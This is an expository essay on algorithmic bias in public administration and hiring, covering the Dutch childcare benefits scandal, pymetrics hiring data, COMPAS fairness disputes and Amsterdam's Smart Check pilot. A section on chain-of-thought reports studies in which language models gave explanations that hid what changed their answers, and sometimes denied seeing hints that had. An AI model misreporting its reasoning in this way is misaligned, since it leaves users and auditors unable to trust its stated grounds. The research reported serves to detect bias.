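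The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen features, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Every month employees manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The department also described the rule differently, saying that in principle employees checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below it.

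A high score could delay a family's benefit payment but didn't stop the benefit for good. The family would usually have to send in documents. The employee who handled the case couldn't see which features had produced the score, so they didn't know why the system had selected the case.

One feature recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though an application also needed other risk features to score highly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed that the model used this feature from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said the model had used it since 2013. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully. But EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality meet that condition, as does anyone else with a valid residence permit, and the model raised their scores too. The department could have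 used lawful residence instead, so the authority found the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory.

Press coverage, such as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), drew attention to people with two nationalities. The model didn't use dual nationality and counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, but the department unlawfully kept those second nationalities on file. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations, including keeping those records and using the nationality feature in the model.

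But the model could also identify immigrants through a second feature. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch lower house, lists the age of a person's citizen service number among the features that raised the score. If the government issued the number long after a person's birth, that person probably immigrated. A naturalized citizen counted as Dutch under the first feature could therefore still get a higher score for having come from abroad.

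The department dropped the nationality feature when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax office said this was because better public information and a better application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications. Nationality might also have become redundant because another feature, such as the age of the number, carried much of the same information. The surviving files don't show whether it did. The inquiry received only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and no record of the model's results, so it couldn't reconstruct how the model had worked.

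The inquiry obtained figures comparing the highest-ranked group with everyone else in a related selection process, known as hot/hor, which reinforced the model's effects.

| Characteristic | Highest-ranked group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income below €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Not Dutch | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

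Income and family situation separated the two groups even more sharply than nationality did. The government explained this partly by the design of the benefit, since families with low incomes receive the largest amounts, but it accepted that the model might also have been biased. Officials chose the model's features and training determined their weights, so a tendency to check poor single parents could have been an unwritten rule. The penalty for foreigners is less clearly an unwritten rule, because somebody had to decide to include nationality.

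Deloitte, the consultancy that helped build the model, warned in 2016 that the department wasn't retraining it regularly and that staff didn't understand the risk scores. Nobody had statistically tested the risk features beforehand.

### What the law and officials did

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped the benefits of thousands of families and ordered them to repay what they had received. Some had to sell their homes and possessions after the authorities refused to restructure their debts. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. DutchNews.nl reported that by December 2021 some 15,000 people had received €30,000 each in compensation and thousands more were waiting for a decision.

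The model can't have caused the harm done before 2013, because the department wasn't using it yet, and it didn't set the penalties. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the inquiry committee listed small errors that had led the tax office to reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit. They included a wrong date of birth, a mistake in the hourly rate, a missing signature and incomplete proof of payment. The committee blamed badly designed laws, officials who treated mistakes as fraud, and administrative courts that accepted this.

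The model's bias and the harsh penalties multiplied each other. In an invented example, staff check 10% of foreign families and 5% of Dutch ones, and 20% of the families in each group have made a small mistake. If the penalty for a mistake is €10,000, the average loss is €200 per foreign family and €100 per Dutch one. If the penalty is €100, the averages are €2 and €1. Foreign families lose twice as much on average in both cases, but only the €10,000 penalty would ruin anyone. Removing nationality from the model would have made the losses more equal without reducing the penalty.

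Some of the discrimination happened without a model, when employees looking for organized fraud searched the records by nationality. In January 2014 they requested a list of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Their own analysis found no connection between nationality and abuse. The next month they ran a similar search for Bulgarians. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), the accounting firm PwC found that tax office instructions allowed employees to assess the risk of fraud by nationality. These instructions were written rules, and an audit of the model wouldn't have found them.

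### When the score is the decision

The data protection authority also considered Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The authority concluded that the article did not cover the risk model because an employee reviewed each application the model selected.

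In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broad view of what counts as a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and the agency outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

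The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

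The ruling doesn't prohibit credit scoring, since Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. It also wouldn't necessarily change the outcome for the Dutch model, where a high score led to a check and not directly to a refusal. But the Court's test depends on what people do with a score, so a bank can't avoid it just by having an employee sign the refusals.

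### Whether reviewers correct the score

If reviewers follow a model in a fixed share of cases, whichever group a person belongs to, and otherwise use their own judgment, then

final gap = share followed × model's gap + (1 − share followed) × reviewers' own gap

Suppose a model recommends 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and reviewers would select both groups at the same rate without the model. If they follow the model half the time, the 30-point gap shrinks to 15 points. If they follow it 90% of the time, the gap is 27 points.

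In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how far people follow biased AI advice when hiring. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. The résumés were of similar quality, but names and group memberships suggested each candidate's race. Without recommendations from a simulated AI system, or with unbiased ones, people selected candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favored one race, people chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

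The 90% figure is the top of the range, and the advice was easy to accept because the résumés were similar. A person who can't tell two candidates apart loses nothing by taking the one the system prefers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about close calls than about cases where the recommended candidate is plainly worse, though recruiters with hundreds of similar résumés face many close calls.

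Reviewers may also follow a model more readily for one group than for another, which the formula above leaves out. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to estimate defendants' risk with the help of a model's score. The score tended to push their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. Reviewers who respond this way can make the gap between groups wider than the model alone would.

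Some reviewers do catch mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at an American child welfare hotline who decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show wrong risk scores for some children. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

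Those workers had their own information about each report. The Dutch employees could request documents, but they didn't know what had made an application look risky. In the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had the patients' records and still corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. So reviewers may need other information to review well, but having it isn't enough.

Managers may also defer to a model when deciding whether to buy one. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models for bias toward one side of workplace questions and found that they uniformly favored using AI in hiring. The paper advises employers not to rely on a language model's opinion about whether to adopt one.

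When a model screens out applicants before a recruiter looks at them, the recruiter's review can remove people the model selected but has little chance of reinstating people it rejected.

### Reusing a score

Once an organization has calculated a score, it can easily reuse that score for other purposes. The Dutch department built its model to find applications that needed checking before payment. According to Tweede Kamer, employees then added the scores to reports of suspected abuse, which they could pass to fraud investigators. Investigators who received a tip from the police or a health service used the scores to see whether it involved many high-risk applicants. The department also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. By January 2018 officials had agreed to add two indicators based on the scores to SyRI, a separate government system for detecting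 fraud.

These uses changed what the score was supposed to mean. The model had learned to separate correct applications from incorrect ones, and an incorrect application could contain an honest mistake. An investigator who took a high score as a sign of fraud was relying on a model whose training label didn't measure fraud. One office could also suspect a family because of a score from another office, without any new evidence.

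A job applicant's results from a single set of tests can carry over from one employer to the next. Many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used software from one vendor, HireVue. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models.

### Four million job applications

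In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied another vendor, pymetrics. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask for the removal of confidential information but could not veto the findings.

Applicants screened by pymetrics played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model was therefore trained on whether people already worked there, not on how well they did the job. If an employer had hired unfairly in the past, its model could favor applicants who played like the people the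 employer had hired. The company tried to remove such bias from each model, and outside researchers, in a study it funded, confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected.

Each model scored applicants between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. It did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers could use the recommendations as they liked, and some divided them into finer grades. But the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They cite earlier research in which recruiters with fewer applications did shortlist 18 to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking.

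Researchers at pymetrics had reported that the recommendations passed the four-fifths rule across all applications combined. The new study finds the same result, then tests each position separately, in line with US guidance for individual employers. It counts a position as having adverse impact on a group if the position fails the rule and the difference in selection rates is statistically significant.

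| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions combined | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.32% | 10.62% | 0.80% | 0.46% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

Combining positions hides these disparities because the fair ones dilute the others. Imagine ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. In nine of them, the model recommends 55 people from each group. In the tenth, it recommends 60 white applicants and 30 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.5. Across all ten jobs, it recommends 55.5% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95. Disparities can also cancel out when two jobs favor different groups. Even grouping the real positions by broad occupation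 hid the disparities, except for Asian and Black applicants in architecture and engineering.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact on them. If the models for those positions had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of these applications would have passed this stage. The figure for Asian applicants was higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied. Testing hundreds of positions could make some look unfair by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants.

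About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could choose whether pymetrics collected it. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the comparison with Black applicants. They expect there was more adverse impact than they measured, since they couldn't count affected applicants with no recorded race or test the excluded positions. The number of people affected is probably higher, but it's less certain that the percentages are, because the applicants and employers that supplied the information may differ from those that didn't.

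The study also doesn't trace the disparities to the training data. Bommasani and colleagues had the models' scores but couldn't see how pymetrics had developed each model. The disparities might come from the employees an employer chose as examples, the random profiles the model compared them with, or the games themselves. So the results are good evidence of unequal outcomes from deployed models, but they don't prove that the models inherited the employers' past bias or show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

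### Rejected everywhere

Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used the same results to judge any other application the person made in that time. In 42 cases it used a single model for positions at different companies, so anyone who applied to two positions that shared a model got the same score for both. Few applicants did this, but far more were scored by different models that had learned similar preferences.

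Of the applicants who applied for exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got none. Most applicants (84%) applied just once.

Even so, these rates are much higher than chance would produce. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The researchers also found significantly more complete rejections than expected when they used the actual rejection rate for each position.

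Some of the excess would probably occur without shared software, because weak candidates tend to do badly everywhere. To address this, the researchers used an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the rate of complete rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and his colleagues designed these applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had no consistently weak candidates to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters might well agree about many of them. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics comes from relying on one vendor.

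A simulation gives a better idea of whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. The company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got recommendations from at least 52. Most people couldn't realistically apply for hundreds of jobs in different places and professions, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them. Under this limit, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation would only get the application to a recruiter.

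### Whether shared models exclude more people

Many writers have concluded that monoculture will shut some people out of work altogether. They discuss, for example, Kyle Behm, an American whom several employers rejected. He learned that they had all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the general conclusion doesn't follow. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a model. Nor does rejection by one employer mean rejection by all. If employers hire in turn from the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up.

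Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two employers with one job each. If the employers share a ranking, C misses out only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If they rank separately, C misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one-third in both cases. With separate rankings, C can miss out even as both employers' second choice, if their first choices are different.

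Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model may change who is left out. If every available model ranked some group last, using one model everywhere would exclude that group, while using several might leave jobs for some members of every group. If no model is that biased, a single model can't exclude a whole group, but several models could still do so by chance. They conclude that neither arrangement is clearly more dangerous for disadvantaged groups.

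Their argument also assumes that all that matters about how applicants are treated is whether they get a job. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote the pymetrics study, holds that applicants have a claim to human consideration. She thinks people whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably object if employers could cheaply spread the chances more widely, for example by each adding some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past a screening model is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job and may never learn how close they came.

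A shared model doesn't reduce the number of jobs, but the number of people out of work at one moment doesn't show how long each of them stays unemployed. If ten people out of 100 are unemployed every year, it matters whether they are the same ten. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment uses up people's savings, damages their health and makes employers less likely to interview them. A shared model that keeps rejecting the same applicants could concentrate this harm even if total unemployment stayed the same.

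The assumption of a fixed number of places also fits some decisions better than others. A bank can lend to everyone above its threshold, and a benefits office can suspend payments to any number of families. If five banks replace five different models with one, an applicant just below the threshold loses four other chances, and the loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan also acknowledge that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work when employers used different models than when they shared one.

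Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information most convincing. Several different models can make up for each other's mistakes, and a single model tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates, so employers learn less about unfamiliar ones. Li, Raymond and Bergman designed their exploring model to avoid that problem. In theory, employers could combine many models into one and keep most of the benefits of variety, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

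They also see an advantage in monoculture, which should make discrimination easier to find and correct because every outcome comes from one algorithm. The pymetrics records support this in part, since a single company held the results for 156 employers. But the company's own researchers had analyzed such records and reported no problem, because they had combined the results for different positions.

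## What it takes to detect a learned bias

Most people who suspect a model of bias are in a weaker position than the researchers at pymetrics. They may lack access to the model or training in how such models work, or the model may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell described these obstacles as three kinds of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity.

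Some companies deliberately keep their models secret. SCHUFA, for example, refuses to reveal the weights behind its credit scores. Companies usually argue that competitors would copy a published model, or that applicants would game it to get results they don't deserve. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both risks can be real. But secrecy can also hide careless or self-serving design, so they think regulators shouldn't accept these arguments without scrutiny.

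Lack of expertise is a problem even when a company publishes everything, because few applicants or judges can read code. Complexity is a problem for experts too, since an engineer can look up every weight in a large network and still be unable to explain why it rejected someone.

A tester can often give a model cases and record the results instead of examining its internal workings, as Collier did at St George's when he compared two entries for the same applicant. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Scheffler a similar description of AI audits in *Opening AI's black box* (2026).

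A model's complexity is almost no obstacle to this kind of testing, since the procedure is the same whether the model has two weights or two billion. Testers don't have to read code, but they still need the expertise to choose the right cases and analyze the results properly. Secrecy remains an obstacle unless they can run the model or see records of its decisions. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that secrecy often keeps journalists and researchers from getting even basic information, let alone the data on individuals that a statistical audit needs.

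Changing one trait at a time also misses some biases. In the earlier lending example, the model used an applicant's district but not their group, so a tester who changed only the group would see no effect, even though the model's scores differed by 11 points between the groups. To find that gap, the tester has to compare results across whole groups.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a court uses a risk score to flag defendants who seem likely to reoffend. In group A, 50% of defendants reoffend, and in group B, 30% do. The score seems to work equally well for both: 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. For 1,000 defendants in each group, the numbers are:

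| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Not flagged and reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Flagged and don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged and don't reoffend | 300 | 580 |

In group A, the score wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 40%. In group B, it wrongly flags 120 of 700, or 17%. Among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

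Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless the score makes no false alarms. The court could lower group A's false alarm rate to 17% and keep v at 60%, but the score would flag only 26% of that group's reoffenders.

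Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

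These results explain much of the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests in the two years after they were scored. The figures below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk.

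| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, as the second row shows, and that an unbiased score produces unequal errors when groups differ in risk. ProPublica replied that this was the view of a judge using the score, and that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal would see it differently.

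Most of the gap in false alarms follows from the difference in arrest rates. If white defendants had the same v and c as Black defendants, Chouldechova's formula would give them a false alarm rate of about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a data error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false alarm rates.

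Differences in criminal record don't explain the whole gap. Among people who weren't arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

She also warns that the data record arrests, not offenses. Suppose half of each group in the invented example reoffends, but police arrest every reoffender in group A and only 60% of those in group B. The records would show reoffending rates of 50% and 30%, and a tester who relied on them would get the error rates wrong.

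Neither side's measure is enough to detect a learned bias. False alarm rates can differ between groups because base rates differ, even if the model has learned nothing false. A score that means the same thing for both groups can still be biased if it predicts the wrong outcome, as the hospital algorithm did. Cofone and Strandburg suggest treating a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate. The developer would have to explain the gap or disclose more about the model. This would not require agreeing on one definition of fairness first, though someone would still have to decide how large a gap calls for an explanation.

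### Asking a model for its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, but it may leave out what changed a decision. A tester who asks a model why it rejected an applicant and checks whether race or sex comes up could therefore miss bias, even though this seems easier than other ways of finding it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, even when the answer there was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

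Later experiments put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer. Barez and colleagues note that other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem.

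Those hints were artificial. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned biases in decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads about 30 applications and suggests traits that might affect the decision.
2. For each trait, a language model writes two versions of every application tested, one with the trait and one without it.
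3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers look at the pairs where the decision changed. They report an unmentioned bias if the changes favor one version by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the trait in no more than 30% of those pairs.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, a net difference of about 93 approvals over 2,500 applications. The model gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

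The researchers tested seven models and found unmentioned biases in all of them, mostly between 1.5 and 6 points. Every unmentioned gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic one favored minority applicants. These findings match An and colleagues' results for women but not for Black men, whom most of the models in that study scored lower. Some models also favored applicants who wrote formally or spoke Spanish, biases that a test limited to race and sex would have missed.

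To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 test cases, and the method detected the bias in 34. The method can't find a bias unless a person or the language model in the first step proposes testing for it, and it can't determine whether an unmentioned factor is improper. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended trait, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed traits to reduce this problem.

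Reading a model's reasoning can still suggest where to look for bias. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning discussed applicants' race and sex much more openly than the other models' reasoning did. But mentioning a trait doesn't prove that it affected the decision, and Grok's reasoning sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not strongly correlated with bias in the answers.

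Whether a test detects bias also depends on how realistic its prompts are. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding realistic details to a hiring prompt, such as the company's name or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Models could also infer an applicant's group from their college, and the resulting bias didn't appear in their written reasoning. The researchers reduced the gaps by finding and neutralizing patterns inside the models that correlated with race and gender, which requires access to a model's internals.

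### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows what testing can do when none of Burrell's obstacles is serious. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers were already sending applications they found suspicious to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often.

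Its developers chose a model whose predictions people can follow feature by feature. They used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postal code. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city also gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the newsroom's tests on data that the city couldn't share under privacy law.

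Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
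| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure made the gap look relatively small. The figures imply that about 60% of foreign applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigation, so a smaller share of foreigners could be wrongly flagged. Foreigners overall were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely.

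The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In an invented example, investigators judged 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating. If the 40 cases in each group that share a label count 1.25 times and the other 60 count 0.83 times, each group has a weighted total of about 50 applicants worth investigating and 50 not. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so a feature that only stands in for nationality no longer helps the model predict it either.

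This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. However, it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as one would expect from the COMPAS arithmetic, and put parents at a greater disadvantage relative to people without children. Before the pilot, the city reported in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

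In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application.

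Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Investigators had judged more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch made the cut-off for flagging people too low, which would explain the extra flags but not who received them. The training data also covered only people caseworkers chose to investigate, so selective labels may have contributed to the change.

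Some of the change may have been due to chance, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for detecting a difference like this. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. The corrected model's good results before the pilot could also have been partly due to chance, for the same reason.

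The city's tests also covered only the groups it had thought to compare. It hadn't compared applicants with and without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag those with children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that a correction for nationality might still leave migrant women worse off. Bano and Zowghi (2026) make the general point that a system can look fair on each trait separately and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of traits. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because five traits with two values each make 32 groups, which would leave an average of 50 applications per group in a pilot of this size.

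All of these tests depended on staff deciding which applications had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this involved subjective judgment. If staff judged foreigners' mistakes more severely, some wrongful flags would count as correct, and none of the four measures would reveal this bias.

The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to screening by caseworkers. It had tested their decisions too and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

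## Who can challenge a biased model

Amsterdam tested its own model and let journalists check the work. Elsewhere, people rejected by a model usually have to rely on discrimination law and whatever information the law lets them demand. Legal scholars disagree about whether a learned bias is harder or easier to challenge than a person's bias.

### How a learned bias can be lawful

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, makes the best-known case that a biased model is harder to challenge. The paper focuses mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination in the United States based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

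One kind of Title VII claim, disparate treatment, usually requires proof of intent. Such a claim seldom helps against a learned bias, because an employer who trains a model on old records may not know which biases the model has learned. Bains also notes in *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for an American civil rights group, that developers of most AI systems don't set out to discriminate.

The other kind is disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. A claim now has three steps:

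1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Barocas and Selbst expected workers to lose at the second step, where an employer can defend a test by showing that it predicts performance, because developers build models to predict performance. The federal guidelines of 1978 accept evidence that a test's scores correlate with important parts of the work, whatever the reason for the correlation.

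A model trained on managers' unfair reviews of women, as in Hellman's example, could pass this test if the employer checked it against later reviews by the same managers. A worker could expose the error only with a better measure of performance than the employer has.

Workers also struggle to prove their case because they rarely have the data to show how a model affects each group, let alone to design a better one. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, argued in 2021 that trade secrecy makes this problem worse.

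### The argument that models are easier to challenge

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, think this pessimism "has it backwards", though they don't claim that models are fair. They argue that courts have never been able to inspect a manager's thoughts either, and that under disparate impact law courts deal with this by looking at results.

The main comparison is with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a case brought on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Wal-Mart had left pay and promotion largely to local managers. The Supreme Court held that the women could not sue as one class because they had not identified a common way in which those managers used their discretion. A model that screens every applicant could be the common practice that their case lacked.

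Kim and Eisler argue that models suit the law better than people do because models are consistent, produce replicable results, and are "flat", meaning that each is a single process.

A simple scoring formula is consistent because it applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager may judge the same résumé differently at different times. Language models vary their answers, but Kim and Eisler argue that the average pattern stays stable. They describe An and colleagues' résumé study as 500 rounds of evaluation, but those rounds reanalyzed existing scores, so they don't show that a model would score the same résumé the same way twice. Other tests found that bias changed with the form of the question, so a worker would have to test the model with the employer's own instructions.

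Replicability means that an expert can run the model again with a changed input and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a manager's past decision. This is possible only if someone has kept the model and its data. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits could not reconstruct the tax office's model because too few files had survived.

Flatness is the most doubtful of the three. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria with habit, mood and office culture, whereas a model has one set of inputs and weights, so the model's own disparity is easy to measure, however complicated the model is. But several programs and then a recruiter may screen the same applicant, as Kim and Eisler acknowledge when they describe what applicants can't see. A worker who proved that a model scored women lower might still be unable to prove that the scores caused the rejections.

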